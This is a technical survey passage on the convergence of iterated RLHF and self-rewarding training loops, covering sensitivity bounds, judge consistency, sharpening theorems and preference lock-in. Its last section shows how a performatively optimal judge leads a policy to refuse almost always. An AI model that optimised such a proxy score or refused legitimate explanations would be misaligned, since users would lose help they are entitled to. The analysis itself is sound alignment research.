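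### Three links in the loop

In each round, the judge's scores determine the policy, the policy's responses become training data, and the data determine the next judge. ("Judge" here includes a trained reward model.) Each link has its own sensitivity:

- s_policy is the largest change in the policy per unit change in the scores.
- s_data is the largest change in the training data per unit change in the policy.
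- s_judge is the largest change in the next judge's scores per unit change in the data.

Multiplying them gives a bound on the whole loop:

change in next scores ≤ s_judge · s_data · s_policy · change in current scores.

If the product is below 1, retraining is a contraction. The change in scores is the largest change for any response, after subtracting any constant shared by all responses to a prompt. The change in policies or data is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any set of outcomes. It runs from 0 to 1 and is half the sum Σ|π(y) − π′(y)| used earlier for the KL penalty.

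The product may greatly overstate the loop's sensitivity, because the three links need not have their worst cases at the same time. For example, if a small change in scores makes the policy switch to a paraphrase of its old answer, the policy has changed completely by this measure. But labellers will probably treat the two answers alike, so the next judge would hardly change.

### From reward to policy

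With a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/λ). Suppose the reward changes from r to r + Δ, and no response's reward changes by more than δ. To bound the effect on the policy, add the change gradually, using the reward r + sΔ as s goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating the optimal policy π_s gives

dπ_s(y)/ds = π_s(y) · (Δ(y) − Δ̄)/λ,

where Δ̄ is the average of Δ under π_s. Total variation therefore grows at a rate of at most 1/(2λ) times the average of |Δ − Δ̄|. Since Δ always lies between −δ and δ, its standard deviation is at most δ, and its average absolute deviation can't be larger than that. Adding up the changes from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

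total variation between the two policies ≤ δ/(2λ).

So s_policy is at most 1/(2λ). This bound cannot be lowered in general. Suppose two answers are equally likely. If the reward for one rises by δ and the reward for the other falls by δ, the probability of the first becomes 1/(1 + exp(−2δ/λ)), which is very close to ½ + δ/(2λ) when δ is small.

For larger changes, the bound exceeds the exact maximum, which is tanh(δ/(2λ)) for any number of answers. The policy reaches this maximum when one of two answers starts δ behind the other and ends δ ahead.

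| KL weight λ | Factor 1/(2λ) | Reward change at which the bound reaches 1 | Largest policy shift if rewards change by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.02 | 46% |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 100% |

The last row uses the penalty weight from the iterated RLHF experiments of Wolf and colleagues. With this weight, the bound is useless once rewards change by 0.0002, because it reaches 1, the largest possible distance between two policies. Without a penalty, no finite factor exists, because the optimal policy outputs only the highest-scoring answer. If two answers are almost tied, an arbitrarily small change in reward can replace one with the other.

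Wolf and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an appendix. They argue, without measuring the sensitivity, that the map from reward model to responses is "generally not ε-sensitive" because small changes in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO finds, so linear convergence is not guaranteed. With a positive λ, the exact optimum does have a finite sensitivity to the scores, but at 5,000 that sensitivity is too large for the theorem to be useful.

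Real policies may be less sensitive than this, partly because the factor is largest when answers are nearly tied. With two answers, the local factor is 2p(1 − p)/λ, where p is the probability of the first. At λ = 0.0001 it is 5,000 when the answers tie, but only 0.9 when one is ahead by 0.001 points. Near-ties are probably common in long texts because many phrasings are equally good, though switching between them may not matter much. Developers also usually stop training before the policy reaches the optimum. Stopping early limits how far the policy moves, but the result then depends on the learning rate and on which responses the policy sampled, which the formula doesn't include.

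### From responses to labels

If a fixed rule labels each response, the labelled data change no more than the policy does, because labelling can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. Preference data contain two independent responses per prompt, so s_data can be as high as 2. At that value, the product of the three sensitivities, s_data × s_judge × 1/(2λ), equals s_judge/λ, which is below 1 only if s_judge is below λ. At λ = 0.0001, every score would have to change by less than 0.0001 even if the entire training set were replaced.

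The condition becomes stricter if the labellers' standards also respond to the policy. If a unit change in the policy changes the label probabilities for a given pair by up to c, then s_data can reach 2 + c. A language-model judge with frozen weights and a fixed prompt has c = 0, however noisy or biased it is. Random errors slightly weaken the response. If a random 5% of verdicts flip, every difference in preference probability shrinks by a tenth.

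Erratic verdicts are a bigger problem under the Wasserstein distance, which the original theorem uses, than under total variation. The Wasserstein distance depends on how similar two texts are, so the theorem's smoothness constant L is small only if similar responses lead to similar gradients, and hence to similar labels. But trivial changes to a response can sharply change a language-model judge's score. Total variation avoids this problem because it ignores similarity, but for the same reason it treats a switch to a paraphrase as a complete change.

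### How consistent are the verdicts?

Researchers have measured judge consistency mainly by presenting the same answers again, either unchanged or in a different order. Repeating an identical request often gives the same verdict. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored each response three times, with exact consistency of 97.3% and 92.3%, respectively. But *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels. The other two judges it tested on MT-Bench were less reliable.

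Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, may explain some of the difference. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Averaging reduces this kind of noise, but it may take many runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that, across 29 tasks, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, about the typical gap between models with neighbouring ranks.

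Changing the order of the answers has a larger and more systematic effect. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges at temperature 0, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. They define position bias as the distance between the first position's win rate and one half. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, where one position won about 69% of the time. Newer models generally had less bias, but GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in model responses, however, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges whose estimated order effect was compatible with zero in both conditions.

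*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compares the effects of repetition and order on the same model. Repeating 493 identical comparisons changed the winner in 1.4% of cases, while swapping the order changed it in 8.8% in one study and 8.5% in another. The model favoured the option shown second in the first study but favoured neither position in the other study, so the bias depended on the question.

The bias also seems to depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench tests. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on a set of summaries and found 908 comparisons in which order affected the verdict. The model consistently favoured the second position in 794 of them and the first in one.

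*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) provides further evidence that these reversals are not just noise. For all four judges it tested, a simple linear classifier could use the judge's internal activations in one order to predict whether swapping the answers would change the verdict.

Judges' consistency also depends on the prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that many judges became less consistent when told to give only a verdict, without explaining it first. Judges also often scored one answer higher when rating two answers separately but preferred the other when comparing them directly.

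A consistent judge can still be a poor one. Llama-3-8B's scores were more repeatable than Qwen2.5-7B's but agreed less with human ratings. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, even though they had the two largest position biases.

A highly repeatable judge can make the training loop less smooth. At temperature 0, the verdict switches when the judge's probability of preferring the first answer passes one half. If the judge's weights change each round, as in self-rewarding training, an update that moves this probability from 0.499 to 0.501 reverses the label. If the label were the probability itself, it would change by only 0.002.

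None of these studies estimates the loop's sensitivity. They keep the answers fixed and vary how, or how often, they present them to the judge. A sensitivity test would instead keep the procedure fixed, change the policy, and measure how much the retrained judge changes. The results are still useful for such a test because they indicate how much disagreement to expect when the policy has not changed.

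### From data to the retrained judge

The contraction theorem bounds this link by L/m, the loss's smoothness divided by its strong convexity. A neural reward model generally has no positive m, and the one in the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues had no positive m at any checkpoint they examined. Many different weights produce the same scores, so the loss is flat in some directions, and it may curve downwards in others. Weight decay, a penalty of (μ/2)‖φ‖² on the parameters, adds μ to the curvature in every direction. To make the loss convex, μ would have to exceed the steepest downward curvature, and a penalty that large might keep the reward model from fitting the preferences.

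Measuring curvature with respect to the scores removes some of these problems, but the Bradley–Terry loss flattens as the model becomes confident. Its curvature with respect to the score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability. This falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.0066 at a gap of 5. If every label for a pair favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it and the final scores depend on when training stops. A judge at temperature 0 produces many such pairs because it nearly always repeats its verdict.

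Without a unique minimum, retraining on the same data can produce different judges. Wolf and colleagues start each round's reward model with a randomly initialised output layer, so the result depends on the random seed as well as the data. Suppose each round would otherwise multiply the loop's distance from its fixed point by ρ, but the seed can change any score by up to e. The errors add up, as they do with the policy's lag in inverse reinforcement learning, so the loop is only guaranteed to get within e/(1 − ρ) of the fixed point. With ρ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, that is 0.1. The effect on the policy can be much larger. At λ = 0.0001, a change of 0.01 in the scores due to the seed could completely change the optimal policy, even if the training data had stopped changing.

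Fixing the seed makes the judge a function of the data, but a small change in the data can still lead training to a different minimum, so this function may jump. Differences between runs can also persist. Wolf and colleagues used several methods to initialise the policy, and with one of them, runs that had strongly over-optimised did not recover in later rounds.

### Judges that change by prompt or rubric

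Parameter distance is undefined when developers change only the judge's instructions. Counting changed words is a poor substitute, since adding "not" to a criterion can reverse it. The same difficulty arises when developers replace the judge with another model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats such a replacement as a change of measuring instrument. Its eight judges include Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. These models have no common parameter space, so the paper compares judges by properties of their verdicts, such as accuracy and position flips.

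Here too, developers can measure the distance between two versions of a judge by how much their scores differ on a fixed set of responses. The result depends on the responses chosen. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench by agreement with the reference labels but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, so two judges that score similarly on one set may differ widely on another.

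Changing the rubric usually makes the scores jump. Suppose developers add a criterion that contributes between 0 and 0.1 to the total score. Subtracting a constant 0.05 makes this a change of at most 0.05 in either direction, so by the tanh formula the new criterion can shift up to 24% of the policy's probability at λ = 0.1 and 99% at λ = 0.01. A rule that switches between rubrics at a threshold, like the padding penalty described earlier, has no finite sensitivity, although a loop that stays away from the threshold may never encounter the jump.

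### Weaker assumptions that might hold

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid strong convexity in the parameters by assuming that the data respond to the model's predictions. Two networks with different weights but the same predictions then count as the same model. Let f and f′ be the predictions of two models, and let ‖f − f′‖ be their root-mean-square difference on a fixed base distribution. The theorem assumes that

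χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε_χ · ‖f − f′‖²,

where χ² is the average, over data from D(f), of the squared relative difference in probability density. It also assumes that the mean squared difference between any two models is at most C times as large on the base distribution as on the data that any deployed model induces. The loss must have strong convexity m in the prediction, and its gradient in the prediction must have length at most g. Retraining then converges to unique predictions if

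√(C · ε_χ) · g/m < 1.

The proof resembles that of the contraction theorem. Let u and u′ be the predictions after retraining on D(f) and D(f′). Strong convexity, together with the fact that each minimises its own loss, gives

m · (average of ‖u − u′‖² over D(f)) ≤ ∫ (p_f − p_f′) · ∇ℓ(u′) · (u′ − u),

where p_f and p_f′ are the two densities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most √χ² · g times the root-mean-square difference between u and u′ on D(f). Dividing by that difference and converting to the base distribution, which costs a factor of √C, gives the condition. The argument requires that averaging two allowed prediction functions give another allowed one. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't satisfy this, and Mofakhami and colleagues then prove convergence only to a small neighbourhood of a stable model.

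The theorem assumes much less about the network but more about the data. Every example that one model induces must be possible under the others, and χ² can be very large even when it is finite. If a response's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to one half, χ² is about 2,500. A small KL penalty is also still a problem. With two equally likely answers, √ε_χ is at least 1/λ. If the loss is half the squared error on scores between 0 and 1, g and m are both 1, so the condition requires λ to be above 1.

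Mofakhami and colleagues' main example better fits a different training loop, in which a judge filters responses from an unchanging language model. In their example, a model rejects some of the samples it receives, with a probability that depends on its prediction, and new samples replace the rejected ones, as when a platform blocks a post and its writer edits it. If the judge's rejection probability varies gradually with the score and is never 1, every response stays possible and a small λ doesn't amplify the judge's errors.

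Another option is to assume an affine response, as Hardt does. If the score of one response can also affect the labels of another, his recursion becomes

f_{t+1} = s + B·f_t,

where s is the stable part and B is a matrix. With finitely many responses, the loop converges from every start exactly when all the eigenvalues of B have absolute values below 1.The reward-to-policy link then has no effect, provided that every response still appears in the training data and the reward model can fit them all. With a small λ, the first condition fails in practice. At λ = 0.0001, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores 0.01 lower, the odds against it are e¹⁰⁰ to 1. It will never appear in the data, so nothing corrects its score. It is also unclear whether labels respond in proportion to scores, since labellers may ignore small changes in style and react strongly to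 large ones.

Farina and Perdomo assume nothing about the response, but their guarantee applies to a mixture of judges and requires low regret, which nobody has shown for neural reward models.

### Estimating sensitivity from a training run

Hardt's two-step method for measuring feedback strength needs only three consecutive judges and a fixed set of test responses. Let d_t be the list of changes in their scores from round t to round t + 1. If the feedback has the same strength b for every response and there is no penalty on the scores, then

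b = (d_{t+1} · d_t) / ‖d_t‖².

If one refit changes two scores by 0.4 and −0.2, and the next changes them by 0.2 and −0.1, then b is 0.5. Calculating this ratio separately for each response shows whether b varies. If responses affect one another through a matrix B, then d_{t+1} = B·d_t, and after several rounds the changes usually align with the direction of strongest feedback. The ratio then approaches the eigenvalue of B that determines whether the loop converges.

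Random variation between refits can seriously bias this estimate. If one judge scores a response too high by chance, the change before it looks too large and the change after it looks too small. If the loop has settled apart from independent random errors of equal size in each refit, the ratio tends to −(1 − b)/2, which is −0.25 when the true b is 0.5. Developers can reduce this bias by measuring b early, while the updates are still large, or by averaging several refitted judges in each round.

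Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, estimate the local derivative of the retraining map G instead. Under smoothness and strong convexity, it is

G′(φ) = −H⁻¹ · E[∇ℓ(z; G(φ)) · ∇_φ log p_φ(z)ᵀ],

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss and p_φ(z) is the probability of data point z when φ is deployed. The last factor describes how a small change in the deployed model affects the probability of each data point. If its formula is unknown, Gao and colleagues estimate it by also deploying slightly altered versions of the model, one for each parameter. That is impractical for a network with millions of parameters, though developers could test a few chosen directions.

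If the data are single responses with fixed labels and the KL-regularised policy is at its exact optimum, the last factor is the gradient of r_φ(y) minus that gradient's average over the policy's responses, all divided by λ. G′ is therefore proportional to the covariance between the loss gradient and the reward gradient, divided by λ. If the reward model can fit the expected label of every response, this covariance is zero and retraining has no local sensitivity, even when λ is small. The bound of 1/(2λ) on how strongly the policy responds does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how well the reward model fits.

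Gao and colleagues' experiments include one loop with a language model. A small router with five features decides whether a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B model should answer a question in a fast or a slow mode. For each question, the router chooses a mode five times, a fixed formula picks the best of the five answers, and the winning mode becomes the training label for the next router. Near the stable point, the derivative's norm was about 0.066. At that rate, three rounds would reduce a small error more than a thousandfold, whereas the guaranteed contraction rate required 55 rounds to bring the error bound below 0.001. Worst-case constants can thus be very pessimistic. But the router has a strongly convex loss and no learned judge, so the 0.066 figure can't be used to estimate the sensitivity of a reward model.

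Stronger feedback also carries random errors from one round to the next. In a synthetic example with a derivative of 0.57, nominal 95% confidence intervals calculated without accounting for these errors contained the correct value only 88.8% of the time. The correction from Gao and colleagues raised this to 94.7%.

Researchers could test a reward model directly at small scale. They could make a copy that adds 0.1 to the score of long answers, train a policy against each version, label the policies' answers, and retrain both reward models. The difference between the retrained scores, divided by 0.1, would estimate the loop's sensitivity in that direction. Repeating each branch with eight seeds would help distinguish the effect from random variation. If a retrained score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error of the estimated sensitivity would be 0.05. Wolf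 and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one GPU for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, so the 16 single rounds in this test would take about 140 hours. The test would give only a lower bound on the worst-case sensitivity, since another direction might produce stronger feedback.

Nobody appears to have published such a test. There are also no published figures for how much a language model trained with PPO changes per unit of reward, or for how much labellers' standards shift with the policy they are labelling. Nor has anyone reported whether new data or a new seed changes a retrained judge more. Gao and colleagues write that the strength of feedback is generally unknown in applications, and this is true of language-model judges.

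## What has been proved about language models that train on their own judgments?

The main theorem about self-rewarding training shows that a model becomes confident in the answers it already favours, whether or not they are correct. The theorem assumes that the reward is the model's own log-probability, which is much simpler than a written verdict from the model. Related theorems cover models retrained on outputs that people select. Repeated retraining converges to the outputs people like best if their preferences stay fixed, but the result can depend on the starting point if their preferences change in response to the model.

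### From written verdicts to log-probabilities

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding training in its present form in January 2024. The first of their three rounds used 3,200 highly ranked human answers and 1,630 grading examples whose scores agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each answer three times, with a short justification and a score out of 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO.

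With GPT-4 as the judge, the second model beat the first on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. The third model beat the second on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

A model's written judgments are hard to analyse, so the theory uses a formula instead. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, a measure of the model's own certainty. Its theory covers a single round of training. Fu and colleagues extend it to many rounds in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, using the log-probability of a response as the reward.

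### What the exact update does

In round t, the reward for response y is log π_t(y|x), and the KL penalty measures distance from the current model π_t, not from the original one. Putting both into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(log π_t(y|x)/λ) = π_t(y|x)^{1 + 1/λ}.

Each round therefore raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/λ and rescales the results to sum to one. At λ = 1, the exponent is 2. If two answers start at 0.6 and 0.4, the first rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. The calculation doesn't use correctness, so the first answer gains just as much if it is wrong.

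The logarithm of the odds between two answers follows the same recursion as the answer-length loop, with no stable signal (a = 0) and a feedback strength of b = 1 + 1/λ, which is above 1 for every λ. A larger penalty λ slows the growth of the log-odds but never stops it. A policy that divides its probability equally among some of the answers does not change, but any imbalance among them grows, and the policy ends up writing only the answer that was most likely at the start.

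The outcome depends heavily on the moving reference. If the penalty always measured distance from the original model, the log-odds would follow ℓ_{t+1} = ℓ_0 + ℓ_t/λ, which converges for any λ above 1. At λ = 2, answers with initial probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would settle at 0.69 and 0.31.

The update also favours the most likely text, which may not contain the most likely final answer. Suppose a model reaches the answer 7 through one text with probability 0.3, and the answer 8 through seven other texts with probability 0.1 each. Squaring these probabilities gives the first text a weight of 0.09 and the other seven a combined weight of 0.07. The probability of answering 8 falls from 0.7 to 0.44 in one round. Majority-vote training, which rewards the most common final answer, would reinforce 8.

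### How many samples does one round need?

A real training run sees only a sample of the model's responses. In each round, Fu and colleagues draw n prompts with two responses each, compute the difference in log-probability within each pair, and fit a new model to those differences. They measure how difficult this is with the policy condition number,

κ_t = the average over prompts of 1/π_t(y*_t(x)|x),

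where y*_t(x) is the model's own most likely response to prompt x. The smallest possible value is 1, for a model that always gives the same response to the same prompt. A few uncertain prompts can make the number large. If the favourite has probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the rest, κ is 51.

The value of κ rises quickly with response length. If no token ever has a probability above 0.9, any particular 100-token response has a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, so κ is at least about 38,000.

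Their lower bound concerns a single round. Call a prompt a failure if the new model gives its own favourite response a probability of at most one half. For any method that learns from n samples, there is a hard case in which the failure rate is at least of order

√(κ_0 · log|Π| / n),

where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose between. The hard case hides the useful information. Most prompts reveal nothing about which model is the right one, and on the others the favourite response is only about twice as likely as each of its many rivals, so the method needs many samples to identify it.

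The threshold of one half comes from greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. Greedy decoding always finds a response whose probability is above one half, but it may miss the most likely response when no response is that likely. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 55% of the time and then continues in one of eleven equally likely ways, but starts with "No" 45% of the time and always continues in the same way. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes", so it misses the most likely full response, which starts with "No".

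### The guarantee for many rounds

The multi-round theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite a probability of at most 1 − δ. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, after T rounds this share is at most

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^{(T−1)/2}].

The theorem requires λ to be at most of order 1/√n, and it makes three further assumptions:

- **Realisability.** The models that training can produce include the exact optimum of the regularised objective.
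- **Minimum confidence.** On every prompt and in every round, the model's favourite response has a probability of at least c.
- **Margin.** On every prompt and in every round, the log-probability of the favourite exceeds that of the runner-up by at least γ.

In one round, whenever the new model writes something other than the old model's favourite response, it loses at least γ in log-probability under the old model. If its average loss is g, it writes other responses at most a fraction g/γ of the time. By Markov's inequality, it then gives them a combined probability of δ or more on at most a fraction g/(γδ) of the prompts. Sampling error adds a term of order √(κ/n) to g, and the KL penalty adds λ log κ, so λ has to be small.

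Fu and colleagues emphasise the second term in the square brackets, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor initial model, first by making the model consistent with itself and then by learning efficiently from samples.

The assumptions weaken that conclusion. Because the minimum confidence c also covers the initial model, κ_0 can't exceed 1/c, so the term that shrinks is never larger than the term that remains. More rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. If every favourite starts with probability 0.01 and n is 10,000, the expression in brackets is at most 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. With exact updates, the favourite's probability only rises, so c is the initial model's confidence on its least certain prompt, and a poor initial model weakens the guarantee however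 many rounds are run.

The proof's central step is a recursion that keeps κ_t from growing. This step has the same problem, because the recursion's limiting value is at least 1 + 1/c, and the minimum-confidence assumption already implies the tighter bound κ_t ≤ 1/c in every round.

The condition on λ also leaves little for later rounds to change. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, a single exact update raises probabilities to the power 101 and turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into about 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

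The guarantee requires a huge number of samples for long responses. For the 100-token responses above, with γ and δ both equal to 0.1, the bound falls below 100% only if n exceeds about 380 million, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The margin γ may be much smaller than 0.1, since a response often has a paraphrase that is almost as likely. A near-tie on one prompt is enough to make γ tiny, although exact ties, as Fu and colleagues point out, are negligible in continuously parameterised models.

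### Confidence and accuracy

The theorem shows that training raises the probability the model gives to its own favourite response. Whether accuracy improves depends on how often the favourite was right to begin with.

Suppose every prompt has two possible answers and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.6. If this more likely answer is correct on 70% of prompts, a sampled answer is correct 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time, and sharpening raises that to 70%. If it is correct on only 30% of prompts, sharpening lowers accuracy from 46% to 30%. In both cases, a user who always took the more likely answer would see no change. Sharpening can therefore improve the accuracy of sampled answers without the model learning anything new, which fits what Yuan and colleagues concluded about their own results.

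He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using the average log-probability per token as the reward. The model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong on 22 problems, changed from wrong to right on two, and changed from right to wrong on one. These are small runs on a small model, but the result is close to what the power formula predicts.

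### The case for a stylised reward

Fu and colleagues defend log-probability as a proxy for the model's own assessment of quality. They note that other researchers use the same reward and cite 2025 work by Du and colleagues in which raw log-probabilities outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. They also argue that experiments with self-rewarding models show large early gains followed by a plateau, the pattern an exponentially shrinking term would produce. Many other processes would produce it too, so it is weak evidence for this mechanism.

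*Self-Improvement in Language Models* is more cautious. It acknowledges that a self-reward may be unrelated to task performance, but treats the success of earlier self-training methods as evidence that the two are often related. On this account, a model may have hidden knowledge, meaning that it gives good responses a high self-reward but has difficulty generating them.

When a model writes a verdict on an answer, the grade comes from π(score | grading instructions, x, y), whereas the probability of the answer is π(y|x). Both come from the same model but with different prompts, so a model can give 2 out of 5 to an answer it writes often. Because answering and grading use the same weights, training the model's answers also changes its grades, but no formula gives the direction of the change.

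The power update therefore doesn't describe the loop that Yuan and colleagues ran, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Their judge also differed from a log-probability because its training began with examples that agreed with human rankings. The analysis by He and colleagues of several rewards based on a model's certainty explicitly excludes self-rewarding judges of this general kind.

### Retraining on outputs that people select

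Image generators often show several pictures for one prompt, and the pictures that users pick can end up in the training data of later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this as a loop. In each round, the current model p_t produces K outputs, and a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is a fixed reward. The next model fits the distribution of the picked outputs exactly.

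When K is very large, the update becomes

p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) · exp(r(x)).

After t rounds, the model is proportional to p_0 · exp(t·r), which is the optimal policy for a KL penalty with weight λ = 1/t. Repeated selection therefore has the same effect as RLHF with a steadily weaker penalty, although the developers never see the reward. If two kinds of output are equally common at first and their rewards differ by one point, the better kind's share rises to 73%, 88% and 95% after one, two and three rounds. When each selection is between only two outputs, the share rises more slowly, to 62%, 72% and 82%.

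Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*),

where r* is the highest reward the initial model can reach. Progress can stop only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. If the initial model gives the top-scoring outputs some positive probability, the loop converges to the initial model restricted to those outputs. Their relative frequencies stay as they were, and everything else disappears.

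This loop can overcome a poor start, because a fixed reward adds the same amount to the log-odds in every round. Suppose the best output starts with a 1% share and its reward is one point higher than any other output's. At large K, its share passes one half in the fifth round. When the reward is the model's own log-probability, each round multiplies the log-odds instead, so an output that starts behind falls further behind.

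The reward here does not adapt, and every user has the same preferences. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by allowing raters with different preferences, and derives formulas for the limit in three regimes.

### Preferences that change with the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the reward adapt too. Their model describes each output x by a feature vector φ(x) of length 1, which might encode topic or tone. Users' preferences are a vector w_t of length at most 1, and the reward is w_t · φ(x). Users choose among K outputs as before, but a parameter τ now multiplies the reward and sets how sharply they discriminate. After the model has trained on their choices, their preferences move a fraction β of the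 way towards the average features of its new outputs:

w_{t+1} = (1 − β)·w_t + β · (average of φ(x) over p_{t+1}).

This can reverse the outcome. Suppose there are two outputs, A and B, with unrelated features, and the model writes A 30% of the time. Users initially prefer A, with a reward gap of 0.2. If their preferences were fixed, the model would end up writing only A. Now suppose their preferences change, with τ = 1, β = 0.5 and K very large. After one round, the model writes A 34% of the time, but users have seen mostly B and now prefer it, with a gap of −0.06. After the second round, the gap is −0.20, and the model moves towards writing only B.

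When all the training data come from the model, every output has an equilibrium in which the model writes only that output and users' preferences match that output's features. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop converges to such an equilibrium if it starts close enough and no other output has the same features. If two outputs have the same features, users can't tell them apart, and the loop may settle on a mixture of both.

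When the features are unrelated, "close enough" means that the output already has more than 87.5% of the probability and the preferences lie within 0.25 of its features. In an experiment on small images in ten classes, lock-in occurred from much further away. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the model's images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats likewise came to dominate when users initially preferred them. But β was only 0.01 in these runs, so 82% of the weight in the final preference vector came from the initial one. The main runs are therefore closer to a test of selection under nearly fixed preferences, though lock-in also appeared when the researchers varied β.

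Mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source gives the loop a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any start. Let η be the share of training data that comes from the model. The condition is

η · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p and L_w bound how far the selected data can move per unit change in the model and in the preferences. The factor of 2 appears because the average features move at most twice as far as the model does in total variation. This is a contraction condition, like the one for repeated retraining.

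The constants are L_p = 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) and L_w = 2τe^{4τ}. At τ = 1, the theorem applies only if the model supplies less than 0.3% of the training data. At τ = 5, the value used in the experiments, the limit is about one part in 10 billion. When the model supplied 10% of the data in the experiments, runs from both starting preferences stayed close to the same balanced mixture of classes. Like Mandal and colleagues' condition for reinforcement learning, the theorem gets the direction of the effect right but sets a far stricter threshold than the experiments needed.

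The preferences in this theorem belong to human users. A language-model judge might change in a similar way if developers retrained it on the policy's outputs, but nobody has shown that its scores would follow this equation.

The table compares these results. The first row assumes exact updates, and the second allows for learning from samples.

| Result | What adapts | What converges, and to what | Main assumptions |
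|---|---|---|---|
| Power update | Model and reward, which is its log-probability | The model, to its initial favourite response on each prompt | No ties |
| *Why Self-Rewarding Works* | The same | The bound on the share of prompts with an unconfident favourite, to a floor of order 1/√n | Realisability; minimum confidence and margin in every round; small λ |
| Ferbach and colleagues | Model only | The model, to its initial distribution restricted to the top-reward outputs | Fixed, bounded reward; exact fit; top outputs possible at the start |
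| Wei and colleagues, model's data only | Model and users' preferences | Both, to a single output and its features | Start close to that output; no other output shares its features |
| Wei and colleagues, with outside data | Model and users' preferences | Both, to one equilibrium from any start | η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1 |

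## Why can a training loop converge and still reward the wrong thing?

A loop has converged when another round of training would change nothing, which can happen whether its answers are good or bad. Three gaps can separate the end point from what people want. The *stability gap* is the difference between the stable point retraining reaches and the performative optimum, as in the biased-coin example. The *objective gap* arises because the optimum is best only by the loop's own loss or reward, and a loss that measures prediction error doesn't measure the quality of answers. The *preference gap* is the difference between the scores that training optimises and what people would prefer. Closing one gap can widen another.

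### Accurate prediction of trivial answers

The objective gap is easiest to see when the reward model is treated as the predictor. Its performative loss is then its average error on the answers it leads the policy to write. Part of that error comes from predicting the average label incorrectly, which a better fit can fix. The rest comes from disagreement among raters, which can be removed only by changing the answers. The loss is therefore low when the policy writes only answers that are easy to score.

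Suppose a policy can either explain something or refuse in one line, and the reference policy does each half the time. Raters score explanations 8 out of 10 on average, with a variance of 4, and every rater scores refusals 3. An accurate judge gives explanations 8 and refusals 3. A policy trained against this judge with a KL weight of 0.5 nearly always explains, and the judge's average squared error is about 4.

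A judge that scores explanations at 0 and refusals at 3 has a much lower error. It is off by 8 points on explanations, but the policy explains only about once in 400 responses, so the average squared error is 0.17. Raters' disagreement alone adds 4 to the squared error for each explanation, so any judge with an average that low must lead to explanations less than 5% of the time. The performatively optimal judge has an error at least that low, so the policy trained on it almost always refuses, even though every label is honest.

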